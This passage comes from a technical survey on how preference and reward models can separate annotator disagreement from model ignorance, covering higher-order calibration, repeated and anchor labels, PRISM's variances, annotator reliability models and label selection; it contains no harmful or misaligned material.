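| SNGP trained on pairs of labels | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its estimate of that error didn't change. In the standard version, the second-order calibration error, which compares predicted variance with squared error within groups of similar predictions, was 0.039 for the ensemble and 0.009 for the SNGP trained on pairs. All the methods trained on the same two labels per image, but those not trained on pairs received the labels as separate examples. The improvement came from keeping the labels paired, not from having more of them. However,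 the methods were tested on photographs from the same source as the training images, not on preferences.

### What higher-order calibration guarantees

Second-order calibration covers the mean and variance of the vote shares, but the entropy split depends on their whole distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore define higher-order calibration for any model that predicts a mixture of possible distributions, as an ensemble does. The mixture must match the true distribution of vote shares among the cases that receive that prediction. Suppose half of an ensemble's members predict a 0.95 probability that a person prefers A, and the other half predict 0.05. The ensemble is higher-order calibrated on this prediction if, among all pairs that receive it, 95% of people prefer A on half the pairs and 5% prefer A on the other half.

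If a model is higher-order calibrated, both parts of the entropy split have an exact meaning. Expected entropy equals the entropy of the pool's true label distributions, averaged over the group. Mutual information equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of those distributions from their mean. Ahdritz and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about how the labels arise, but the Bayesian defence of the split requires the model to be well specified, which they note is often difficult or impossible to verify.

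The guarantee applies to group averages, not to individual pairs. Suppose the pool is evenly divided on half the pairs in a group and unanimous for A on the rest. A higher-order calibrated model assigns every pair in the group 0.5 bits of aleatoric and 0.31 bits of epistemic uncertainty, although the true entropy of each pair is either 1 bit or 0. A model that ignores its input can still be higher-order calibrated if it always predicts the overall mixture of vote shares. Its aleatoric estimate would be right on average but useless for deciding which pairs to flag. The guarantee also covers only pairs from the same source as the calibration data, so it may not extend to unfamiliar options.

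Two labels per pair aren't quite enough for the entropy split. Ahdritz and colleagues show that k labels per case determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵏ. Two labels are therefore enough for the Brier entropy 4p(1 − p), which involves only p and p², but not for Shannon entropy, which the entropy split uses and which isn't a polynomial in p. Suppose people choose A half the time across a group of pairs, and two people disagree on a third of the pairs. Expected entropy could then be as low as 0.67 bits, if people are unanimous on a third of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest, or as high as 0.74 bits, if every pair splits about 79 to 21 one way or the other. Two labels leave a fairly small gap in this example, but closing it completely takes more labels per pair.

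To achieve approximate higher-order calibration, a developer can start with an ordinary model, group the cases by its predictions, and collect k labels for a sample of cases in each group. The observed vote shares then serve as the group's predicted mixture. For two possible answers and two labels per case, Ahdritz and colleagues prove that about 1,000 cases per group are enough to keep the error in the distribution of observed two-label results below 0.1 with 95% probability.

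They tried this procedure on CIFAR-10H with a network trained on one label per image. They divided the images into 100 groups by predicted category and confidence, calibrated on half the images and tested on the rest. The aleatoric estimate became more accurate with more labels per image, with a significant gain beyond two labels. The images with the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty were mostly unusual views that people recognised easily. Those with the lowest ratio were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures on which annotators had disagreed.

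### What the disagreement consists of

Labels from different people can show that a pool of annotators splits 50–50 on a comparison, but not whether they firmly disagree or are guessing. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) ask in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* which explanations for a split a developer can distinguish from the labels alone.

They code a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1, and the absence of a strict preference as 0. The last category covers ties, refusals and options a person can't compare. Each annotator has an average answer m to the comparison, between −1 and 1. Three quantities then describe the pool:

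| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Overall preference, μ | The average of m across annotators |
| Persistent disagreement, τ | The variance of m across annotators |
| Non-binary mass, α | The average chance that an annotator has no strict preference |

If the form allows only A or B, people without a preference must pick one, and Saravanan and colleagues assume they do so by tossing a fair coin. The share of labels for A is then (1 + μ)/2. Unlimited anonymous labels reveal μ exactly, but they leave τ and α undetermined within these limits:

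α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The limits arise because an annotator who has no preference with probability a must have an average answer m with |m| ≤ 1 − a. Averaging this inequality over the pool gives the limit on α. Since m² ≤ |m|, it is also true that m² ≤ 1 − a, and averaging this gives μ² + τ ≤ 1 − α, the limit on τ. Saravanan and colleagues also prove that every combination of α and τ within the limits describes some possible pool with exactly the same labels.

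If 70% of labels favour A, for example, μ is 0.4, but τ could take different values. It is 0.84 if 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B. It is zero if each person chooses A 70% of the time. The same labels could also arise if 40% of people always choose A and the other 60% have no preference and choose at random.

To measure τ, a developer can ask the same person twice. With answers coded as +1 and −1, two labels disagree exactly when their product is −1, so

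P(disagree) = (1 − E[Y₁Y₂]) / 2

For two different people, the labels are independent and each has mean μ, so E[Y₁Y₂] = μ². For one person asked twice, each label has mean m, and averaging m² across the pool gives μ² + τ. Therefore

D_diff = (1 − μ²)/2

D_same = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

D_diff − D_same = τ/2

where D_diff is the chance that two people disagree and D_same the chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions. In the 70–30 example, two people disagree 42% of the time. If individuals contradict themselves 12% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.12) = 0.6, so most of the disagreement is persistent.

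Asking one person repeatedly can't replace collecting labels from different people. The table shows four situations in which half of all single labels favour A. The first three are the even splits that Saravanan and colleagues use to illustrate their theorem, and the last adapts the example of the clear X-rays to preferences.

| Situation | Two people disagree | One person changes answer | People abstain if allowed |
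|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a strict preference, but it varies at random from moment to moment | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| The pool is unanimous on each pair, but the model can't predict the direction | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If one person labels the same comparison twice, the two labels will match both when the pool is firmly divided and when it is unanimous but the model can't predict its choice. Only labels from different people distinguish disagreement from ignorance. Repeat labels from the same person distinguish lasting disagreement from momentary noise, and an abstain option reveals people who have no preference.

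Used together, repeats and labels from different people divide the variance of a label into three parts. For a group of pairs that the model treats alike, with D_diff and D_same averaged over the group,

p̄(1 − p̄) = ½D_same + ½(D_diff − D_same) + [p̄(1 − p̄) − ½D_diff]

The terms on the right are, in order, momentary noise, lasting disagreement and ignorance. If p̄ is 0.5, different people disagree 40% of the time and individuals contradict themselves 10% of the time, the terms are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05. Without repeat labels from the same person, the developer would know only that noise and disagreement together account for 0.20.

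### How well the designs would work with real annotators

The formula for τ assumes that only a person's lasting views link their two answers. But people who remember their first answer may repeat it. This would lower D_same and make noise look like lasting disagreement, so a developer should leave time between the two questions.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on simulated annotators who fit the model. Each comparison called for one of three responses: treating disagreement as noise, personalising the system's behaviour, or asking for more input. With anonymous labels alone, choosing the right response was close to guessing. Repeating comparisons identified persistent disagreement but not missing preferences, and letting annotators abstain did the reverse. Only using both together reliably identified all three cases.

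Measuring these quantities for a single comparison can also take many labels. Suppose τ and α each lie at least 0.1 from the thresholds that determine the response. To guarantee the right choice with 95% probability, their bound requires about 61,000 ordinary labels, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 labels with an abstain option. The bound is conservative, and their simulations used far fewer labels, but a developer would probably still have to average over many comparisons.

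Studies of annotators give some support to treating part of the disagreement as indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the two responses before choosing. Annotators who switched between the responses at least twice disagreed more often, while re-reading was more common among those who agreed. The study found no bias towards either position, which fits the fair-coin assumption. However, a bias only among undecided people would be harder to detect.

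*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that votes near 50–50 may mean that two options are about equally good or that annotators didn't pay enough attention to tell them apart. In its model, the information in each label grows with the square of an attention parameter, so an annotator who is half as attentive provides a quarter as much information. Labels from two inattentive people look like labels from a pool with high aleatoric uncertainty, and more labels of the same quality only confirm the even split. More careful judgments might reveal a clear preference, but neither paired labels nor repeats would show this.

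A low abstention rate may reflect annotators' habits as well as their views. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) examined a dataset in which annotators could mark an example as very unclear. They did so in 3,411 of 211,225 cases (1.6%), and some annotators with at least 100 labels never used the option. The study also describes an annotator whose apparent disagreement with colleagues came partly from having labelled only 184 of 1,677 items. Without annotator identifiers, a developer can't find such problems or tell whether two labels came from the same person.

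Even a reliable estimate of τ doesn't show that people hold different values. Saravanan and colleagues note that annotators may also differ consistently because they interpret the task differently or apply different standards. Some causes identified in *Diverging Preferences*, such as ambiguous prompts, could produce such lasting differences.

### Choices among three options

Asking each person to choose once among three options can reveal differences between people. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known response features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights differ between people. They aim to recover the distribution of these weights across the annotator pool.

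One choice between two options from each person isn't enough, even with infinitely many people. Suppose half the pool has weights β and the other half has the opposite weights, −β. If d is the difference between the two options' features, the share who choose A is

½σ(βᵀd) + ½σ(−βᵀd) = ½

for any pair and any β. A pool in which nobody cares about any feature gives the same result.

Adding a third option separates these pools. Suppose the three options have values of −1, 0 and 1 on a single feature, and in one pool half the people give that feature a weight of 3 and half a weight of −3. Only about 5% of that pool choose the middle option, compared with a third of the indifferent pool.

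Chidambaram and colleagues use an economics theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012), which shows that a single choice from each person among three or more options determines the whole distribution of weights. The theorem assumes unlimited people, linear rewards, and options whose features vary enough. It also assumes that the options a person sees don't depend on that person's weights, and that extreme weights are sufficiently rare. Many two-way choices from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has a great many features.

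They tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. An algorithm tried to discover the groups from one choice per user and train a language model for each. When users chose between two options, the best models for the opposed groups predicted 52% and 55% of their group's preferences. With three options, both figures rose to 58%, while accuracy for the remaining group fell from 65% to 63%. Models trained with much more data and the true groups reached 76% and 77% for the opposed groups. A third option therefore helped where the theory predicted it would, but models trained on one choice per person still missed most of the possible improvement.

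### What shared structure can add

Defenders of single-label data can point out that the theorem of Saravanan and colleagues considers one comparison at a time, but the same option may appear in several. Suppose each pair of 100 options gets one label. If everyone agrees on a ranking, the labels will never form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the pool of annotators is evenly divided on every pair and a different person labels each one, about a quarter of all groups of three options will form such a cycle, or roughly 40,000 of 161,700. One label per pair is therefore more than enough to distinguish these two cases.

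This requires several options that people have compared with each other. In HelpSteer3-Preference, each prompt has only two responses, so there are no cycles to count. A neural network has to rely on similarities between prompts and responses instead, which assumes that people split in similar ways on similar pairs. If vote shares vary in ways the network can't fit, the X-ray problem returns. On a rapidly varying curve, Johnson and colleagues found the same overconfidence that Jiménez and colleagues did, even with many single labels.

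Information about annotators can also provide structure. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) suggests giving the model details such as each annotator's age or location, if developers already know that preferences are polarised and that these details predict which way people lean. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine the average reward across different types of people. It also finds that even minimal information about annotators helps, and that with feedback from every type, developers can learn the best single system for the whole population.

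Linking each person's answers to different questions doesn't require repeats, but it assumes that people's preferences on one question help predict their preferences on another. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users from four countries who each answered 32 opinion questions. Their algorithm didn't know the countries, yet its models predicted preferences about as accurately as models trained with that information. But this is weak evidence that the algorithm found the groups, because a single model trained on everyone was almost as accurate.

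Assumptions about structure alone can also decide the answer. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero et al., 2026) compares two populations that rank options a, b and c. In one, all six rankings are equally common. In the other, half the people rank them a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a. Every pair of options splits 50–50 in both cases, so pairwise votes can't distinguish the two populations. Several measures of how strongly an option divides people therefore require choices among three options.

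Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that pairwise votes are sufficient under either of two standard assumptions. One is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. The other is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The two assumptions give different answers when people split 50–50 on every pair of three options, a, b and c. Under Plackett–Luce, the options have equal scores, so all six rankings are equally common. If preferences are single-peaked with b in the middle, nobody can rank b last, so half the population must rank the options a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. The pairwise votes can't show which assumption is right, but asking people to choose among all three options would, because a third of the first population would choose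 b and nobody in the second would.

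## Models that report disagreement and ignorance separately

When two explanations fit the same votes, an assumption about how people rank options can decide between them. Many researchers build such assumptions into the preference model. They give it an output for disagreement, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry model lacks, and sometimes another for ignorance. The meaning of these outputs depends on whether the labels or the assumptions determine them. If the assumptions do, different assumptions could produce different outputs from the same labels.

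### Scores with a variance

The earliest of these designs, from 2023, is distributional preference learning. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed it as a response to hidden context. The model predicts a distribution of scores for each option, covering the scores that different people, or people following different instructions, would give it. In the mean-and-variance version, a network outputs the mean r(A) and variance v(A) of a normal distribution, and the predicted share who prefer A to B is

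P(A ≻ B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B)))

The categorical version instead assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. It then calculates the chance that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B, counting each tie as half a win. Both versions train on ordinary comparisons by maximising the probability of the observed choices.

In a test with artificial data, the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at the number itself, while half the people valued an option above 0.8 at twice the number and the other half valued it at zero. The models correctly predicted high variance only for the options above 0.8, although they were not given each person's group.

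The normal distribution is still a restrictive assumption in this example. The option 0.9 has a mean utility of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.9. With those correct values, the mean-and-variance model predicts that 67% of people prefer it to the option 0.5, but only half do. The model can match the votes only if its mean or variance is wrong.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested whether the method detects hidden context in HH-RLHF's mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They measured the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain:

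r² = Var(r) / (Var(r) + average v)

For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models detected the mixture, since r² was lowest when the labels were combined, but their estimates of hidden context differed widely on the same data. With helpfulness labels alone, hidden context accounted for 11% of the variation under the mean-and-variance model and 37% under the categorical model.

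The variance can also make a preference model more cautious. When the researchers ranked responses by the first percentile of their predicted scores instead of the mean, the categorical model preferred the harmful answer on 13.4% of the trick prompts, down from 32.1%, and judged helpfulness just as accurately. For the mean-and-variance model, the rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method doesn't try to capture uncertainty from limited data, and *Diverging Preferences* interprets its predicted variance as variation between users. Both variances are meant to be aleatoric, so a developer who also wants to measure the model's ignorance needs something more, such as an ensemble of these models.

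### Why comparisons do not determine the variance

Suppose each comparison includes normally distributed noise with variance 1, and disagreement adds extra variance. If A's mean margin is 1 and there is no extra variance, the probability of a vote for A is Φ(1/√1), or 84%. If the mean margin is 2 and the extra variance is 3, the probability is Φ(2/√4), also 84%. Votes on this pair therefore can't show whether people agree that A is slightly better or disagree about A but rate it much better on average.

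Fang and colleagues prove that the problem remains even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. Adding a constant to every mean leaves all predictions unchanged, as does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. In a Bradley-Terry model, only the first change preserves the predictions, because the fixed amount of noise determines the scale of the scores.

People usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the scale factor can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted vote. The comparisons therefore can't show which prompts have the most divisive responses. If the factor were the same for all prompts, it wouldn't matter much to a developer who only wanted to rank options by how divisive they are. A network still produces a ranking across prompts because it uses the same features for all of them, but that ranking depends on the assumption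 that scores and variances follow those features in the same way for every prompt.

Each prompt also has too few comparisons. With K responses, the model has 2K − 2 unknowns after fixing the constant and the scale, and K(K − 1)/2 vote shares to fit. A prompt needs at least four responses to have as many shares as unknowns. HelpSteer3-Preference has two responses per prompt, which gives one share for two unknowns.

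Even a model that predicts the votes well can give misleading variances. In the 80–20 pool, where the minority reverses the majority's ranking of A, B and C, no Bradley-Terry model can match the 80% majority on every pair. A normal model with standard deviations of 0.05 for A and B and 1 for C can predict 80%, 80% and 82%, and more extreme standard deviations can bring all three predictions as close to 80% as we like. These standard deviations seem to show that people disagree about C and hardly at all about A. But a model with a standard deviation of 1 for A and 0.05 for B and C fits equally well. In the actual pool, A and C are equally divisive, and everyone puts B in the middle.

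The model fails here because it draws each option's score independently, but the people who rank A first all rank C last. Its predicted shares are useful for estimating disagreement about a pair, but its variances don't show which option people disagree about.

### Anchor labels

Fang and colleagues restore identification by adding ratings of single responses, which they call anchor labels. Each rating records whether a response is above a low threshold τ₁ and whether it is above a high threshold τ₂, so it amounts to calling the response bad, normal or good. If qₖ is the share of ratings above threshold τₖ and zₖ = Φ⁻¹(qₖ), the normal model gives

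√v = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + √v z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people put a response above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the upper one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If 97.7% put it above the lower threshold instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 1. The ratings identify both the mean and the standard deviation without the comparisons, provided that the scores are normally distributed and everyone uses the same thresholds.

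The model is Llama 3 with one output for the mean and another for the variance. Training minimises the loss on the vote shares plus a multiple of the loss on the ratings. Fang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, both outputs converge to the true values at a rate limited by the smaller of the two datasets. In simulations, the model with anchors recovered the true means and variances, but models trained only on comparisons did not.

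Preference datasets rarely include such ratings, so AI systems supplied them in the experiments with real preference data. An existing reward model, Skywork, or one of two DeepSeek language models scored each response, and the researchers set the thresholds at fixed quantiles of those scores. The table shows results for three-billion-parameter reward models, with anchors from the smaller DeepSeek judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All three models trained on vote shares. The RewardBench and PPE-P columns give accuracy, and the last column gives the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

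| Training data and model | RewardBench | PPE-P | Error on PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Bradley-Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, normal without anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref, normal with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3, Bradley-Terry | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, normal without anchors | 78.7% | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3, normal with anchors | 83.8% | 61.4% | 0.246 |

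The anchors clearly improved accuracy on RewardBench. On PPE-P, the benchmark of human preferences, the anchored model did slightly better than Bradley-Terry after training on HelpSteer3 and slightly worse after training on MultiPref. The gains may not come from identification, because the anchors also give the model a capable AI judge's assessment of each response, which the other two models did not receive.

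A more basic problem is that the theorem applies only to ratings that vary from person to person, while here one fixed score determines both anchor labels for a response. If the network could predict that score perfectly, a variance of zero would minimize the loss on the ratings, however much people disagreed. The learned variance therefore partly measures how hard it is to predict an AI judge's rating, which is closer to ignorance than to annotator disagreement.

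The variance still helped Fang and colleagues choose among several responses to each prompt. When they subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from each response's score before picking the highest, another reward model scored their choices higher than when they used the original scores. The anchored models also remained stable during reinforcement learning, while the normal model without anchors deteriorated quickly. These results don't show what the variance measures, since a penalty can help whether it lowers the scores of divisive responses or poorly predicted ones.

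### Separate heads

A model can derive its estimates of disagreement and ignorance from the same predicted probabilities, as the entropy split does. According to a seminar abstract from CRIL (2026), a French computer science laboratory, estimates obtained this way are typically strongly correlated. The margin effect is one reason in a Bradley-Terry ensemble. Moving the members' margins from −1 and 1 to 3 and 5 reduces both mutual information and expected entropy, the latter from 0.84 to 0.17 bits.

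One way to avoid this link is to train a separate head, or output layer, for each quantity. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this with credal sets, which are sets of candidate probability distributions. The size of the set represents epistemic uncertainty, and the noise within its members represents aleatoric uncertainty. Each head has its own training signal, and the aleatoric head trains directly on annotators' disagreement.

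*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data*, presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, applies the idea to preferences. One head learns the population's average preference, and another learns a proxy for how widely preferences vary. Training signals for the two disjoint heads follow separate paths, so an error in one head's output doesn't adjust the other head.

The researchers first tested the model on artificial data for which they could calculate both kinds of uncertainty exactly. It ranked items by epistemic uncertainty substantially better than the baseline did, and by aleatoric uncertainty about as well. They then used a subset of HelpSteer3 on which annotators disagreed. The baseline's two estimates were strongly correlated there, and the disjoint heads made them much less correlated. The artificial data provide stronger evidence because the estimates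 can be compared with the true uncertainties. The HelpSteer3 result shows only that the two estimates differ.

In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design on text classification. Their system predicts concepts that people can interpret, then uses them to predict a final label. For restaurant reviews from the CEBaB dataset, the concepts are food quality, service, ambiance and noise level. Five different heads on a frozen language model each predict the concepts, and the variance of their predictions is the epistemic estimate. Another head learns to predict annotators' uncertainty about each concept, and its prediction is the aleatoric estimate.

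The researchers varied the training signal for this last head. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two quantities rank the reviews identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

| Training signal for the aleatoric estimate | Aleatoric estimate and annotators' uncertainty | Epistemic estimate and prediction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' uncertainty | 0.785 | 0.287 |
| A loss that lets the model predict its own noise level | 0.523 | 0.279 |
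| Entropy of the predictions | 0.412 | 0.281 |
| None, with a substitute measure | 0.356 | 0.285 |

The first column suggests that much of the aleatoric estimate's accuracy comes from the annotators' labels. A model trained without them still gets a moderate correlation, but it has to infer the ambiguity from how hard its training labels are to predict, which also depends on what the model has failed to learn. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a model must train on human disagreement to measure it.

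On CEBaB, however, they predict the share of annotators who answered "unknown" because they couldn't judge a concept from the review, which isn't quite disagreement. If a review never mentions noise, every annotator may choose "unknown", and the share reaches its maximum even though they all agree. For preferences, this resembles the share of people with no strict preference, which can be high without any lasting disagreement. That share can include both ties and incomparable options, and Saravanan and colleagues prove that when the two share one answer category, their proportions can't be determined from the answers.

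The same base model had much lower aleatoric correlations on two other datasets with human labels, 0.198 for emotions and 0.445 for hate speech. The best alternative method had even lower correlations, 0.118 and 0.271. Predicting where annotators will be uncertain therefore seems much harder on some tasks than on restaurant reviews.

The second column of the table hardly changes because the epistemic estimate comes from other heads. This confirms that the two outputs are independent in the architecture, but it is not evidence that the epistemic one measures ignorance. Its correlation with errors is modest and depends on how the researchers built the ensemble. The correlation was 0.189 with three heads and 0.312 with fifteen, and with five heads it fell from 0.287 to 0.198 when they all used the same dropout rate. Prediction errors are also an imperfect test, because a model can make them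 on ambiguous reviews even when it predicts exactly how annotators are divided. Error in the predicted vote shares would be a better target, and two independent labels per item are enough to estimate its average.

### What a low correlation can show

A low correlation between the disagreement and ignorance estimates does not by itself show that a model has separated the two, because random numbers would also have a low correlation with any useful estimate. Researchers often present a low correlation as evidence of separation. Fang and colleagues make a related argument about the mean and variance, which were strongly correlated in the normal model without anchors and less so in the anchored ones.

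Noise alone can lower the correlation between the two estimates. Suppose two correct estimates have a correlation of 0.8, and we add independent noise to each with the same variance as the estimate. The correlation drops to 0.4, even though both estimates are now less accurate.

Disagreement and ignorance may also be correlated in reality. If a dataset contains many questions about recipes and few about abortion, the questions that divide people most will also be the ones with the least data. Correct estimates of the two should then be correlated, so a model whose estimates were uncorrelated on this dataset would be wrong about at least one of them.

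A more informative test compares each estimate with both targets. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) does part of this for a facial-expression recognition model. The aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.657 with annotator disagreement, but the epistemic estimate's correlation was nearly as high, at 0.586. Anyone who saw only the epistemic result might have concluded that this estimate measures disagreement.

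Ambiguous faces were nevertheless concentrated where the aleatoric estimate was high, and images unlike the training data were concentrated where the epistemic estimate was high. So a fairly high correlation with disagreement doesn't prove that an epistemic estimate is useless either, because ambiguous faces may be harder to learn.

The most direct test for preference models would control both disagreement and ignorance. Researchers could take pairs with many independent labels, train on different numbers of those labels, and compare pairs on which people agree with pairs on which they don't. A good measure of ignorance should fall as the model learns from more labels, and a good measure of disagreement should approach the split in the full set of labels.

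### PRISM and the name of its variance

The reward model in *PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) has eight heads, called experts, on top of a frozen language model. Each expert predicts a mean score and a standard deviation for every response. Differences between the experts' means represent conflicting preferences, whereas in most ensembles differences between members represent ignorance. The variance within each expert represents what Zhou and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty.

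Training has two stages. In the first, all the experts learn from ordinary comparisons with equal weights. If m is an expert's mean margin for A over B and V is the sum of its two variances, its predicted probability is approximately

P = σ(m / √(1 + λV)), with λ = π/8

A large variance pushes the prediction towards 0.5 and reduces how much a label changes the expert's means. The experts can therefore specialise in the comparisons they predict well. In the second stage, the experts stay fixed, and a router learns how much weight to give each one based on the prompt and sometimes added context, such as a grading criterion.

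The experts specialised when trained on RPR, an artificial dataset in which the better of two responses depends on a stated criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour. They formed two groups whose rankings were strongly negatively correlated. PRISM's average accuracy on RPR was 83.2%, compared with 65.9% for a single Bradley-Terry model. But another mixture model with access to the same context reached 82.2%, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from the variances. The conflicts in RPR are also between criteria, not people.

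Whether the variance within an expert deserves the name "epistemic" depends on what makes it grow. Zhou and colleagues show that it increases when a label contradicts the expert's prediction, which they describe as the expert admitting ignorance. Their argument can be extended to a pair on which a share q of people prefer A. For one expert considered alone, the average slope of the loss with respect to V is

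λm(q − P) / (2(1 + λV)^(3/2))

If the expert's mean margin m is positive, training raises the variance V when P is greater than q and lowers it when P is less than q. V stops changing when P equals q. If 70% of people choose A and m stays at 2, V settles at about 11.6, and further labels from the same pool won't reduce it.

Zhou and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as low-conviction judgments caused by ambiguity or lack of expertise, which refers to the annotators' uncertainty and not the model's. For the model, such judgments are label noise that remains however well it learns the annotator pool's vote shares, so this uncertainty behaves as aleatoric uncertainty.

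Their main evidence for the epistemic reading is that the average variance was 25% higher on RewardBench than on HelpSteer2, which was part of the training data. Unfamiliarity could explain the increase, but so could annotator disagreement, since RewardBench may contain more pairs that resemble training comparisons with conflicting labels. Nothing in the loss directly raises the variance on responses that the training data don't cover.

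To justify either name, researchers would need cases in which the two explanations predict different results:

| Case | If the variance measures disagreement or noise | If the variance measures ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Well-studied pair that divides people | High | Low |
| Unfamiliar pair on which people would agree | Low | High |
| Many more labels of the same kind | Approaches a fixed value | Approaches zero |

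The same caution applies to differences between ensemble members. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains an ensemble so that the share of members preferring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If half the members predict 0.95 and half predict 0.05, the right conclusion is that annotators are evenly divided, but the usual entropy split would attribute most of that uncertainty to model ignorance.

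Even a name that describes the training labels can be misleading. The forum post *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* examines ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 named heads for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Only one head predicted human judgments better than chance on HH-RLHF, but 17 or 18 did on RewardBench and HelpSteer2, so what a head measures can depend on the data a developer applies it to.

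PRISM's variance may still be useful, even if it needs a different name. Zhou and colleagues trained three language models with different versions of PRISM's reward and tested them on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The models scored 3.75, 6.55 and 20.2 with the version that used the variances, compared with 3.05, 6.15 and 19.2 with the experts' weighted mean scores. The gains are consistent but small, and the variances may not account for all of them, because the version that used them also compared each response with a reference answer.

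### Annotators who differ in reliability

A different approach models the annotators. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone shares one reward function but that some people follow it more reliably than others. For an annotator with recorded traits x, such as age or education,

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(ρ(x)[r(A) − r(B)])

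where ρ(x) is the annotator's reliability. If the margin is 1, for example, 88% of annotators with a reliability of 2 choose A, compared with 62% of those with a reliability of 0.5.

This model treats all differences between annotators as differences in reliability. Annotators with positive reliability all tend towards the same option. Someone who consistently prefers the other option gets a negative reliability, which Liu and colleagues interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. In the 80–20 pool, the minority rank the options in reverse, so the model could classify them as adversaries when they may just have different values. The labels alone are not enough to decide whether the minority's choices should count.

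The formula also has the same scaling problem as the normal model, because doubling every reward and halving every reliability changes no prediction. Liu and colleagues solve it by assuming that part of the reliability function is known. In their experiment with human data, they fix the coefficient of one recorded trait at 1. This sets the scale, but it also assumes that the trait increases reliability. If the trait actually lowers it, the best fit reverses the sign of every reliability and ranks the responses in reverse order.

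Under these assumptions, the method measures ignorance. It models rewards as a linear function of features from a frozen language model and gives each reward a confidence interval that also allows for error in the estimated reliabilities. In simulations, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true reward 92% to 95% of the time. As the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 600, the average width of the interval for one response fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Unlike PRISM's variance, the width of these intervals shrinks towards zero with more data even if annotators keep disagreeing. It would also shrink if the assumption of a shared reward were false.

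Liu and colleagues then applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM Alignment, a dataset with 1,500 annotators from 75 countries that is unrelated to the PRISM model. Estimated reliability was 0.283 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group, and 0.079 lower for people who were unsure whether they had used a language model. These differences may reflect attention or expertise, but people whose tastes are closer to the majority's would also appear more reliable.

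They chose among 20 to 128 responses to each prompt with a cautious rule that used the lower ends of the confidence intervals. Another reward model then scored the chosen responses. The cautious rule did better than the corresponding ordinary rule in 17 of 20 comparisons, usually by less than 2%.

The intervals for the difference in reward between two responses are less reliable. Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two estimated rewards, arguing that the responses are independent because they come from different language models. But both estimates use the same fitted parameters, so their errors are usually correlated, and the variance of the difference also depends on their covariance. For two identical responses, that variance is zero, but their formula gives twice the variance of a single reward. In one of their examples, the estimated rewards differ by 0.02 and the interval runs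 from −1.14 to 1.18, so they call the comparison a tie. Much of that width may come from uncertainty that the two scores share and that has no effect on which response people prefer.

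## How confusing the two misdirects requests for human judgment

Estimating disagreement and ignorance separately is useful only if it changes what a developer does. It could change which comparisons the developer sends to people, since a labelling budget usually covers only a small share of the comparisons.

### What total entropy selects and what it misses

Suppose 100 people have voted on one pair of responses and split 50–50. Nobody has voted on a second pair, but the preference model predicts that 90% of people will choose response A, and this prediction deserves about as much weight as five votes. If m is the predicted share choosing A and n is the total evidence, counted in votes, one more vote reduces the expected squared error in the predicted share by m(1 − m)/(n + 1)².

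| Pair | Total entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Error removed by one more vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split after 100 votes | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.00002 |
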